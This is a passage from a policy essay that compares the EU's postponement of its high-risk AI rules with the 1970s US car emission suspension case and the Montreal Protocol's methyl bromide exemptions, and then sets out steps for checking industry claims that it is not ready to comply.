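In the reform it proposed on 16 December 2025, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the European Commission described the repeated extensions as "only a short-term solution" that could not solve the underlying structural problems.

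### The reform proposed in December 2025

The Commission now wants to reduce the work instead of adding time. Among other changes, it would:

- end the five-year limit on certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews that depend on the device's risk;
- relax the requirements for the person in charge of regulatory compliance at a manufacturer;
- involve the European Medicines Agency in coordinating national authorities, and tighten the monitoring of notified bodies.

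The Commission estimates that the measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It again did not carry out an impact assessment, writing that there were no viable alternatives to the measures. Of the 427 valid replies to its call for evidence, 61 per cent came from companies and business associations, and one reply came from a consumer organisation.

Fewer recertifications would free assessors for devices that have never had an MDR certificate, so this part of the reform deals with the shortage directly. Notified bodies would also look less often at devices they have already approved. By June 2026 the member states broadly supported the proposal, but several were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications. Some also feared that lower fees for small manufacturers would threaten the finances of notified bodies, which could make the shortage worse.

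In early December 2026 Parliament's public health committee adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*). The committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a text with the Council. The Commission has also adopted a separate regulation, dated 4 May 2026, to make notified bodies' assessments more predictable (MedTech Europe, *MedTech Monthly*, 2026).

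The reform could also change which AI rules apply to medical devices. The Commission proposed limiting the AI Act's application to them, so that device law would mostly govern them instead. In the May 2026 deal that led to the postponement of the high-risk AI rules, negotiators kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, had wanted a sector-specific approach. Its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* calls the device-law reform the "critical vehicle" for the association's remaining concerns.

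### Notified bodies for AI

The number of notified bodies under the AI Act is unclear. In a recital to the 2026 amendment, EU legislators named member states' late conformity assessment frameworks as one of the problems behind it, but did not say how many bodies had been designated. Since many countries were also late in naming their authorities, the number was probably very small.

Legislators took two steps to increase certification capacity. Under recital 17 of the amendment, an organisation that wants to assess both AI and products such as medical devices can make a single application where the product law provides for one. Under recital 18, bodies that already assess such products may, under certain conditions, also assess the high-risk AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, without waiting for a separate AI designation.

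This temporary power ends on 27 January 2028, before the high-risk rules for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, so existing bodies can use it only for manufacturers that want an early assessment. By the time the rules begin, the bodies will need their own designation under the AI Act, for which they can apply at any time. The power gives them time to learn the work, but it would have been much more useful if the rules had begun in August 2027, as originally planned.

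If designation for AI took the 842 days it took for medical devices, a body that applied on the day the amendment came into force would be ready in mid-November 2028, three and a half months after the rules for products start. It should be quicker, because the AI Act does not require the joint inspections by experts from several countries that slowed designation under the MDR. But applicants still need a working national authority, and the assessors need staff who understand AI. In medical technology, many of the organisations best placed to do this are still working through MDR applications.

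The 18-month power does not help providers of stand-alone biometric systems, because no existing product law covers the assessment of those systems. The rules for these systems start earlier, on 2 December 2027, and without standards, providers must use a notified body designated for AI. The Commission itself will be responsible for assessing systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside check before sale.

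The AI postponement has no conditions like those of 2023. A biometrics company gets the same sixteen months whether it has prepared its documents or done nothing. In July 2026 legislators could hardly have required a signed contract, because a provider can't sign with a body that no country has designated yet. They could still have set a deadline for a quality management system and a technical file, neither of which depends on an assessor.

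## The dispute over whether US carmakers could cut emissions by 1975

In 1970 the US Congress set conditions for extra time in the same law as the deadline, whereas EU legislators set them for medical devices only after manufacturers had fallen behind. *Public Law 91-604* (1970), the Clean Air Amendments, required cars from model year 1975 to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the rules had allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, had to fall by 90 per cent from model year 1976.

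No American carmaker could meet these limits in 1970, and Congress knew it. Lawyers call such a rule technology-forcing because it sets a limit that current technology can't meet and relies on the deadline to make companies develop something better. The laws of 1965 and 1967 had let officials set only limits that existing technology could reach, and progress had been slow. The federal health secretary told senators in 1967 that the technology had "tended to meander along" until some regulation spurred it.

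### The test for a one-year suspension

Congress allowed for the possibility that the technology would not arrive in time. From January 1972 a carmaker could ask the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. The EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. It could agree only if its Administrator found that all four of these conditions held, as set out in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court ruling that later tested them:

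1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. The company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits.
3. The company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time.
4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information had indicated that the technology was available.

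Each condition guarded against a different kind of self-serving claim. The first required more than a correct claim about the technology, because a delay could benefit a company and still do the public more harm than good. The second denied extra time to a company that was unready because it had not tried. The third made the company prove its claim, since it owned the test cars and the results. The fourth brought in outside expertise from the Academy, a private body that advises the government. Congress had it study the question continuously, so the EPA did not have to choose between the industry's engineers and its own.

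Congress also capped any extension at one year. When the EPA granted one, it had to set interim limits as strict as available technology allowed, after considering cost. Nothing in this design is specific to cars, so a legislature could write a similar test into a law on AI.

### The EPA's refusal in 1972

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) followed within about three weeks. On 12 May William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first Administrator, refused all five.

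The EPA had results from 500 test cars, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by suppliers of emission controls. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system where leftover fuel and carbon monoxide burn off on a coating of precious metal such as platinum. Only one car, a Chrysler, met both limits, and only if the EPA ignored some high readings that it blamed on engine faults. The law required a car to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and no car with a complete 1975 system had yet driven that far.

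Ruckelshaus therefore relied on a forecast. EPA staff started from a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when a new engine has settled, and adjusted them for things like the lead in fuel, which ruins converters. They then multiplied the result by a factor for wear:

50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

The answer depends heavily on that factor. Suppose a car emits 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. With 0.80, the EPA's average factor for Ford, it would emit 0.22 grams at 50,000 miles, about half the limit of 0.41. With 2.5, the factor the Academy used, it would emit 0.68 grams and fail. A factor below 1 means that cars get cleaner as they age. The EPA's factor was that low partly because the agency assumed that owners would replace the converter once, which none of the companies had tried in their tests.

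The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology "is not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might still succeed if owners could replace converters, low-lead fuel was on sale and the EPA averaged emissions across production cars. Ruckelshaus considered the refusal consistent with this report, since the cars only had to be ready for 1975.

### Who had to prove what

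The four American companies went to court, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA in an opinion by Judge Harold Leventhal.

The court divided the burden of proof according to who held the information. The companies had to produce their test data, which they had done, and show only that the technology was probably unavailable. The EPA could still use a forecast to refuse them a delay, but then it had to show that its own forecasting method was reliable.

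This seems a sensible way to handle a readiness claim, but the companies chose which systems to test and how much to spend on them. Poor results from a half-hearted programme would therefore have looked much like those from a serious one. Only the good-faith condition dealt with this problem, and Ruckelshaus had not yet ruled on it.

### Forecasts from test data

GM argued that "available" meant available on the day a company applied. The court disagreed because carmakers' own engineers admitted that they could keep improving the technology during the roughly two years needed to prepare production of a new model. The EPA could therefore base its forecasts on existing devices, as long as it did not rely on "crystal ball" speculation.

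The judges found the actual forecast too weak to outweigh the test results:

- EPA staff added 10 per cent for the effect of lead and did not explain where the figure came from.
- They removed high readings from Chrysler's best car because of engine faults, although cars on the road have engine faults too.
- GM had done little testing of precious-metal converters. The staff took the emissions of a GM car with no converter and calculated what a converter tested mostly on Fords would have removed.
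- They gave no margin of error, while the Academy put the error in the companies' data alone at 20 to 30 per cent.

In the end the forecast rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to the EPA, but thought judges were not competent to review technical matters such as "dynamometer extrapolations". He would have required the EPA to let its opponents question the method before it decided, even if this took another 30 days. The EPA did not publish the details of its method until July 1972, more than two months after the refusal.

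Later events support Bazelon. In March 1973 the EPA sent the carmakers a proposed new method. EPA and company staff discussed it, and the agency then dropped or changed many of the disputed features. The companies were useful reviewers because they had a strong incentive to look for faults.

### The unequal costs of a wrong decision

George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued that the agency should refuse to suspend the limits if it was in doubt. It could still relax them later if nobody could comply, but it could not recover the lost year if it suspended them and the technology turned out to be ready.

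The court came to the opposite conclusion. It expected that wrongly suspending the limits would do little damage, because 1974 models already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, and the Academy had estimated that one more year would have a small effect. Wrongly refusing a suspension would endanger an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. Everyone could see that the EPA would never shut the industry down, so the agency would have to relax the limits at the last moment.

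Late relief of this kind would have punished the company that had tried hardest, which the court thought was Ford. Engineers expected the cleanest cars to drive worse, so if Ford had retooled for the strict limits and the EPA had then loosened them for a slower rival, the rival's cars would have been more attractive. The same objection applies to any last-minute postponement, including the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI, which the Jacques Delors Centre criticised for its cost to companies that had prepared early.

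Allen's argument was stronger than the court allowed if delays are repeated. The harm from a one-year delay may be small, but the same reasoning can be used to justify another delay the next year, and the small harms add up. Leventhal saw this danger and wrote that the ruling gave no support for further suspensions because Congress had set an absolute standard for 1976, but Congress later moved that date.

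The judges also exempted light trucks from the strict limits, holding that Congress had meant those limits only for passenger cars. International Harvester's vehicles hauled heavy loads and could not comply without losing that ability. The EPA had answered that other companies could satisfy the demand for new cars. The court's ruling resolved this part of the dispute without giving manufacturers more time.

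### One more year, with converters in California

When the EPA held new hearings in March 1973, there was better evidence that carmakers could meet the limits. Six of GM's latest test cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits and two nearly did. The Academy now concluded that ordinary engines with converters would pass the official tests and that companies could build enough of them. But it doubted that the cars would stay within the limits in everyday use, and a majority of its committee thought a one-year suspension "prudent".

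Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973, in a decision printed in the Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The EPA had refused extra time when the Academy called the technology unavailable, but granted it when the Academy thought the technology would mostly work. This was partly because the court had told the EPA to weigh the risks. The EPA had also redone its forecast with more data and much more caution, counting a type of car as ready only if it was 95 per cent confident that the car would meet the limits. It found that GM could meet them on at least 93 per cent of its sales, Ford on 55 per cent, American Motors and International Harvester on 26 per cent, and Chrysler on none. The total was 66 per cent of sales, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to satisfy the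 basic demand for cars.

The deciding argument was about manufacturing. Companies expected to sell at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year, and nobody had mass-produced converters of this kind. GM warned that it had skipped its normal testing of new machinery and that serious production problems were very probable. Ruckelshaus wrote that such warnings might have deserved little weight if they had come only from the carmakers, who wanted the delay. But Walker Manufacturing, which made converter parts, expressed the same fear in the strongest terms, and another supplier, W. R. Grace, agreed less emphatically. Both stood to lose sales if the EPA postponed the limits. The other suppliers were more confident about their own plants but did not deny that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Regulators can easily check a claim of unreadiness by asking companies that would lose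 from a delay, but the EU's consultations on its AI postponement had no obvious equivalent.

EPA staff also found that carmakers' claims about converter failures did not hold up. The companies reported that 10 to 20 per cent of converters had failed in tests, and Chrysler mentioned up to 40 per cent, but they had often counted any physical damage as a failure. When the staff compared five melted or cracked converters from Ford's tests with fourteen intact ones, they found no statistically significant difference in performance. One badly melted Chrysler converter still removed 70 per cent of the hydrocarbons and 90 per cent of the carbon monoxide.

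The interim limits, in grams per mile, lay between the 1974 limits and the ones Congress had wanted.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limits for 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim limits for 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

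Ruckelshaus expected most models to meet the national limits without converters. The California limits were strict enough to require converters on every passenger car sold there, about a tenth of the national market. Each carmaker would have to make some, learn from its mistakes and be better prepared for 1976. A single national limit would have put most of the work on converters on the companies with the dirtiest engines. Ford and GM had themselves proposed starting in California.

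### Chrysler and the good-faith condition

The good-faith condition proved hard to use. Chrysler spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as GM and Ford did. In 1972 it had good results with converters from Engelhard, the leading supplier, but signed with Universal Oil Products, whose converters of that type it had never tested on a car. The EPA subpoenaed Chrysler's internal minutes and found that price had been a dominant influence on the choice, which saved about $5 a car.

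Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money, but concluded "with serious reservations" that it had met the condition of good faith. A finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975 and put thousands of innocent employees out of work. The law offered no smaller penalty, so the EPA was bound to hesitate without certain proof. A fee on each car above the limit would have been much easier to impose. Congress introduced such fees in 1977, but for heavy trucks.

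### Honda's engine

Honda met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. Its CVCC engine has a small extra chamber beside each cylinder. A spark lights a rich mixture of fuel and air there, and the flame spreads into a much thinner mixture in the cylinder, which burns more completely than in an ordinary engine. All the Honda cars that the EPA tested easily met the limits. Honda reported that a Chevrolet Vega, a small GM car, also met them and used less fuel after Honda converted it to the same design.

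The EPA's tests of Honda's engine showed that the limits were technically achievable, at least for small cars, but not that Detroit could build ten million such engines by 1975. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors all said they could not install the engine on any model by 1976, and Ford and Chrysler thought a complete changeover would take a decade. Ruckelshaus accepted that adapting the existing production lines would take well over five years. Strict limits would have given Honda an advantage over its American rivals, so the EPA's tests were better evidence than the company's announcements. The EPA said it had not verified Honda's latest claim, about a full-sized Chevrolet.

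Honda's success was more damaging to the carmakers' claim that they had done all they could. Ruckelshaus wrote that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if the carmakers had started work on such engines early in 1971. He called their slowness "disturbing and frustrating" but did not call it bad faith, because the engine's promise was easier to see in 1973 than in 1971.

### Whether carmakers had held work back

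Congress had reason to be suspicious of the industry when it wrote the test. In January 1969 the Justice Department had sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to delay emission controls. The companies had shared patents on such devices since 1955. A confidential department memorandum, reprinted by the Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution, describes evidence from a grand jury that they had also agreed to announce and install new devices only on a common date. Two examples stand out:

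- By 1961 carmakers were fitting a simple valve in California that returns leaking gases to the engine. Internal documents indicated that GM and Ford could have put it on all their 1962 models nationwide. The industry waited until 1963.
- In March 1964 the trade association announced that cars for California would have exhaust controls from the 1967 models. A company document shows that management had ordered preparations for 1966 and recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". In June California's regulator approved four devices from outside suppliers, which under state law made controls compulsory on 1966 models. By August the carmakers had announced that they would install their own systems on those models.

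In the second example, at least one company was publicly aiming for a date it knew it might be able to beat. California exposed this by finding other suppliers who were ready, without seeing any company files.

The memorandum is a prosecutor's account that no court tested, and the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. The department's lawyers thought the evidence was too weak to show that carmakers had boycotted the outside devices, and wrote that the carmakers' own systems compared favourably with those devices. The devices of the early 1960s were much simpler than those needed to meet the 1975 limits. The case still supports making companies prove that they are unready, but it doesn't show that anyone was hiding a working converter in 1972.

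The settlement also barred the companies for ten years from giving regulators a joint statement about whether or when they could meet a standard, unless the agency gave written permission. At the 1973 hearings they spoke separately and disagreed. Ford and GM thought a limited introduction of converters was feasible, while Chrysler opposed it. A trade association would probably have presented one position for all of them.

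### When cars met the original limits

More postponements followed the one-year suspension. In July 1973 the EPA also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for a year. In June 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress froze the standards for 1975 and 1976 models, according to a court ruling reproduced by the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). In March 1975 the EPA granted another year because converters might release sulphuric acid. President Gerald Ford had asked Congress to change the car rules as part of an energy bill, according to a draft statement in a White House file, Loen and Leppert's *Auto Emission Standards* (1975). Congress set new dates in 1977.

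| Pollutant | Original limit, in grams per mile | Original model year | Model year in which it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some engines until 1982 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

For nitrogen oxides, Congress chose a looser limit of 1.0 from 1981 and returned to 0.4 only in 1990, in the law that set the 1994 start. The reason given for delay had changed from factories to fuel supplies and then to acid. The EPA had to justify its delays under the conditions of the 1970 law, but Congress could change the dates without applying any test.

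The converters came on time, and carmakers put them on roughly 85 per cent of the 1975 models sold in the United States, although Ruckelshaus had expected them mainly in California. GM fitted them to its whole American range. Because the converters cleaned the exhaust, GM's engineers could tune the engines for better fuel economy, which mattered a great deal after the embargo. The mass-production failures that GM had called very probable did not stop its assembly lines. The comparison isn't perfect, because GM's converters only had to meet the interim limits and the company could have left them off some models if supplies had run short. Still, the production risk that decided the 1973 case looks exaggerated in hindsight, at least for the largest carmaker.

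### Did the deadline work, and was it worth the cost?

David Gerard and Lester Lave, who studied the episode in 2005, saw it as a case in which regulation brought new technology into use. Carmakers introduced the catalytic converter in 1975 and, around 1981, a better version that also removes nitrogen oxides. Without a deadline, they would have had little reason to do either, because a driver who pays for a cleaner car shares the benefit with everyone else in the city.

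Economists were more critical of the cost. Lawrence White argued in 1982 that the strictest limits cost more than the extra clean air was worth. Lave reached a similar view of the emission rules in a 1986 Brookings book with Robert Crandall, Howard Gruenspecht and Theodore Keeler. Lave's two positions are consistent, since a deadline can force companies to develop a technology and still require more of it than people would choose to pay for. Gruenspecht also found that strict limits on new cars can raise total pollution for a few years, because higher prices lead people to keep their old cars longer. The D.C. Circuit had raised this concern in 1973.

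Cost estimates fell quickly once companies had to do the work. In January 1972 the Academy expected the 1975 controls to add about $214 to the price of a car compared with the previous system. A year later it estimated about $160, including $57 for the converter.

The benefits are harder to count. In 1997 the EPA estimated that the whole Clean Air Act had produced benefits of about $22 trillion between 1970 and 1990, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. Most of the benefits came from cutting fine particles, many of them from power stations and factories, so the estimate is of little use for judging the car rules. But converters needed unleaded fuel, and the switch to it helped remove lead, which damages children's brains, from the air. Critics who counted only the three exhaust gases left out this benefit.

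Another criticism is that the short deadline pushed companies towards the quickest solution, adding catalytic converters to existing engines, when more time might have led to a cleaner engine. The court took this possibility seriously in 1973, and so did the Academy, which preferred Honda's CVCC engine. Later events count against the criticism, because carmakers greatly improved converters over the following decades and Honda eventually gave up the CVCC engine and used converters too.

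It is also unclear how much the deadline sped up emissions cuts. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, told the 1973 hearing that the industry had agreed at the White House in 1969 to reach clean-car goals by 1980, before Congress brought the date forward. The hydrocarbon limit did not take effect until 1980. But the 1975 models had to emit about half as much hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide as the 1974 models, and a voluntary goal for 1980 gave carmakers no reason to make that cut five years early.

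## Exemptions from the ban on methyl bromide

The Clean Air Act let US carmakers get one extra year to meet its emission limits. Exemptions from the methyl bromide ban, which took effect in developed countries in 2005, required a new application every year. Each government applied for its own farmers who wanted to keep using the chemical, and an international committee of experts checked each application. Governments approved exemptions for about 16,050 tonnes in developed countries in 2005. The last exemption, for 2025, was for 2.85 tonnes.

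Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into the soil before planting to kill fungi, weeds and other pests. Food companies also used it against insects in mills and stored food. It is very poisonous to people, and the gas that escapes damages the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. World consumption was 64,428 tonnes in 1991, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 October 2013* (2013). In 1992 governments added methyl bromide to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that harm the ozone layer. Developed countries had to end production and imports by 1 January 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for certain uses.

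### What a country had to show

In 1997 governments agreed on the conditions for a "critical use" exemption, which are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A country had to show that:

- losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption;
- growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment and suited their crop;
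- they were taking all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions;
- existing stocks could not meet the need;
- it had research under way to develop alternatives and bring them into use.

The condition about alternatives is a readiness claim. The research condition has the same purpose as the good-faith test for carmakers but is easier to check, because a country either has a research programme or doesn't.

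The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a standing body of experts, reviews everything on this list except market disruption. The country that wants the exemption decides that for itself, and this economic judgement is the one most open to pressure from growers.

### One yearly round

The panel gives the reviews to its methyl bromide committee, which had 18 members from 15 countries in 2024. The EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014) describes how the United States obtained its exemption for 2014:

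1. In June 2011 the EPA asked growers to apply. They sent data on how much methyl bromide they used, what the alternatives would cost and what research they were doing.
2. EPA staff compared this with government and academic data and rejected some applications. They found, for example, that Florida growers of tomatoes, peppers and eggplants had feasible alternatives.
3. On 31 January 2012 the United States nominated 442 tonnes, including 415 for strawberry fields.
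4. The committee sent questions in February and published interim recommendations in May, with more questions about dried fruit, cured ham and strawberries. The US government replied in August.
5. In November 2012 the treaty's member governments approved the full 442 tonnes.
6. The EPA issued the permits on 31 July 2014, seven months into the year they covered.

The committee relies on published field trials and commercial practice. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) sets out the standard doses the committee uses to test a request. For example, a country might request 200 tonnes of gas to treat 1,000 hectares of strawberries at 20 grams per square metre. The committee's maximum for fungi is 12.5 grams if growers cover the soil with a film that holds the gas in, which reduces the total to 125 tonnes. If growers treat only the planting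 rows, the committee normally counts 67 per cent of the area, which reduces the total to about 84 tonnes. The committee makes exceptions where local law requires a higher dose or restricts the film.

The committee can also recommend no exemption, or say it cannot assess a request and ask for more information. It has recommended a smaller exemption than a country requested because the country failed to show that growers had no alternative for part of the crop.

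### Strawberries and the total exemptions

Strawberry growing was the largest American use of methyl bromide to stay exempt until the country's exemptions ended. The table gives the amounts in tonnes. They come from TEAP, except for the 2025 approval, which comes from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year | Developed countries, nominated | Developed countries, approved | US strawberry fields, nominated | US strawberry fields, approved |
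|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 2,469 | 2,053 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 1,918 | 1,731 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 1,605 | 1,350 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,863 | 1,103 | 1,007 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 754 | 678 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 415 | 415 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 232 | 232 |
| 2018 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

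The committee's cuts probably explain much of the gap between the nominated and approved amounts in the early years. For 2025 it recommended all 2.85 tonnes nominated. Developing countries had their own exemptions from 2015, which peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016 and ended with 19 tonnes for South Africa in 2023.

Over twelve seasons, US strawberry growers received 88 per cent of the methyl bromide their government requested. But California's growers cut their use by nearly 80 per cent between 1991 and 2012 while planting more land, according to a letter from the State of California (2012).

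European growers stopped using methyl bromide much sooner. Spain had an exemption of 556 tonnes for its strawberry fields in 2005 and 499 in 2006, but only 80 kilograms in 2007. Italy's exemption fell from 407 tonnes to 320 and then to none. This weakens the American claim that no alternative was feasible but doesn't disprove it, because soils, pests and pesticide laws differ. California, for instance, limits how much of one major substitute, 1,3-dichloropropene, growers may use in each area.

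Methyl iodide worked in the field as a substitute for methyl bromide but still failed. Mixed with another fumigant, it was a promising replacement on strawberries, but it raised substantial concerns when California assessed it (Legal Planet, 2013). The state approved it in 2010, and the manufacturer withdrew it from the US market in 2012. Someone looking only at yields would have considered it ready.

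At the treaty's 2013 meeting, the United States said it intended to stop using methyl bromide by 2017. Governments agreed to consider one more request for California and to approve enough for 2016 to let growers finish switching that year. The exemption expired at the end of 2016 (California Department of Pesticide Regulation, 2024).

### Criticism of the exemptions

The best-documented complaint is about stockpiles. US companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the 7,170 tonnes American growers used for critical uses in 2005. Companies still produced or imported another 7,613 tonnes for those uses that year, although the 1997 conditions allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient. In reply, TEAP points out that private companies own the stocks, may hold them for other customers or exempt uses, and need some in reserve. Governments had partly dealt with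 the problem in 2004 with a "double cap", which distinguished old stocks from new production. They later required countries to cover any use above their production limit from stocks. In August 2005, the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) allowed growers another 611 tonnes from existing stocks.

A related objection is that the people who wanted the exemption supplied the evidence for it. The 2005 figures give this some support. Reporting countries used only about 72 per cent of the amount approved for them, and the EU used 58 per cent. Growers may have exaggerated their needs, or national authorities may have been stricter than the treaty required. But the committee did not have to accept applicants' data, since it could apply its standard doses and compare the claims with independent trials. The EPA also turned down growers who had not provided "rigorous and convincing evidence".

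Governments sometimes set the committee's advice aside. In 2003 they could not agree on the first exemptions and had to call an extraordinary meeting, the first in the treaty's history. Ten years later, Australia complained that the committee's recommendation for its strawberry nurseries was too small and that it still needed the full quantity. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2013) records that governments approved 29.76 tonnes, essentially all that Australia had asked for, on the condition that it submit its research results for the panel to consider. The condition did little to reduce Australia's exemption, which was still 28.98 tonnes in 2022. In the decision on Canada's exemption for 2025, governments referred to the committee's work and wrote that all members "should strive to respect the results of that work".

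Critics have also objected to the experts' ties to industry. In a field this small, many experts on methyl bromide have worked with the growers who use it or the companies that sell it. Members must publish declarations of interest under guidelines that governments adopted in 2012. The declarations published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2026) show that Ian Porter, one of the committee's chairs, has a professional interest in replacing methyl bromide because he has led research into alternatives. In 2024, when Canada was the only applicant, the committee had no Canadian member. Declarations disclose such ties but don't remove them, and because the committee decides by consensus, one member with an interest could withhold agreement to press for a different figure.

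The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in his 2013 book *From Precaution to Profit* that the exemptions put the profits of California's strawberry industry ahead of protecting the ozone layer. The U.S. government, in its strategy for phasing out the chemical, had called its continued requests "a statement of practical reality" that did not weaken its commitment to alternatives. Both descriptions fit the figures. American use kept falling, but the exemptions for developed countries totaled about 60,000 tonnes over 21 years, nearly as much as the world consumed in 1991, and the United States received about 69 per cent of that.

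### Why the exemptions shrank

Each exemption lasted a year, and the ban applied again if nobody renewed it, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules unconditionally. The committee used the latest approved amount as the baseline for the next request, and in 2004 governments agreed to avoid increases except in unforeseen circumstances.

It also helped that the committee could reduce an exemption gradually. It could recommend a lower dose or exclude the fields where an alternative already worked, without having to decide whether all strawberry growers were ready. Ginger, golf courses, tobacco, cocoa beans and pistachios dropped off the American list completely, according to *List of Critical Uses*.

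But yearly review did not always reduce the amount. Canada's exemption for strawberry nurseries on Prince Edward Island stayed at 5.261 tonnes from 2011 to 2020. The main obstacle was a provincial rule that barred growers from using chloropicrin, the leading substitute, on its own, because the province feared for the island's groundwater. But the province did allow a fumigant that was one-third chloropicrin, and the grower's tests since 2015 had found neither chemical in the groundwater. The committee concluded that chloropicrin could replace methyl bromide if the province allowed it, and that growing the plants indoors without soil was also suitable, but it could not change the province's rule. The exemption ended after Canada set a date for its last request, and in June 2025 Canadian regulators cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl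 bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

The speed of the decline also depended on national policy. The EU made the second-largest request in 2005 and none for 2009, while the United States continued to receive exemptions until 2016 under the same conditions and committee.

Governments never required yearly approval for quarantine and pre-shipment uses, which are meant to stop pests from spreading through trade. TEAP (2026) reports that countries consumed about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for these uses in 2024, only about 20 per cent less than a few years earlier, although alternatives exist for many of them. The United States is the only country that counts soil treatment in plant nurseries as a quarantine use.

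In 2015, Californians used about 2.7 million pounds (1,220 tonnes) of methyl bromide on field soil, more than three times the critical-use exemption for the whole country. The excess probably consisted of nursery treatments and use of old stocks. The approved tonnes for strawberries therefore make growers' move to alternatives look larger than it was.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A scientist can test a substitute for methyl bromide by treating neighbouring plots of strawberries with each chemical and comparing the yields. Other researchers can repeat the trial on different soil, and most growers would accept yield as a fair measure. No comparable trial can show whether a company is ready to comply with the EU's high-risk AI rules, because the law sets no threshold for qualities such as robustness.

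Crops also change more slowly than AI models. A fumigant trial from 2006 is still useful ten years later, but results for one AI model may be of little use for judging its successor, so a standing panel for AI would have to update its evidence much more often.

The methyl bromide committee also worked in tonnes, so governments could approve 415 tonnes instead of 500. A duty to keep logs can't be reduced in this way, but governments could divide an AI law by duty or by type of system, so that each application is about a specific missing item. That would mean more cases to review, though growers solved a similar problem by applying in groups, with just over 140 nominations for 2005.

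The timeline of the methyl bromide exemption process would be harder to copy for AI rules. More than three years passed between the EPA's call for applications for 2014 exemptions and its final permits, more than twice the length of the EU's sixteen-month postponement for stand-alone high-risk AI systems.

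## How an outside party could check a readiness claim about AI

The experts who reviewed methyl bromide exemptions had published criteria and a yearly schedule, and they could recommend smaller exemptions than a country wanted. AI rules have no equivalent reviewers. When EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, they got their information about the standards from the bodies writing those standards, and their information about costs from companies that would have to comply. An outsider could have checked both, because much of the evidence was public and a few identifiable organisations held the rest.

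### Seven steps

1. State exactly what is missing, with the stage it has reached and the day the duty starts. For example, anyone can test the claim that "on 2 August 2026 the Official Journal will contain no standard on data quality". CEN and CENELEC hold the drafts. The Official Journal and the EU's database of notified bodies, both public, show what already has legal effect.
2. Ask whether the law needs the item or whether it only makes compliance cheaper. A lawyer can answer this from the text, separately for each kind of system. If the issue is cost, the checker needs quotes from laboratories, legal bills and staff hours, which companies hold. Consultations are a poor substitute. The European Union proposal for the delay drew on 718 replies from the spring of 2025 and 513 from the autumn, but such replies mostly show what people find difficult, not what they have spent.
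3. Find out who controls delivery and who gains from delay. The evidence is in membership lists, minutes and votes, which the standards bodies keep largely confidential. An interest in delay tells the checker which statements to confirm elsewhere.
4. Look for anyone who already complies, or nearly does. Companies hold technical files and test results, and national authorities hold reports from supervised trials. Firms that sell testing are also worth asking, since a delay costs them business.
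5. Estimate the completion date from past progress. This takes the date of every stage so far and the target that applied at the time. The standards bodies have the full record, though newsletters and official presentations contain a lot of it.
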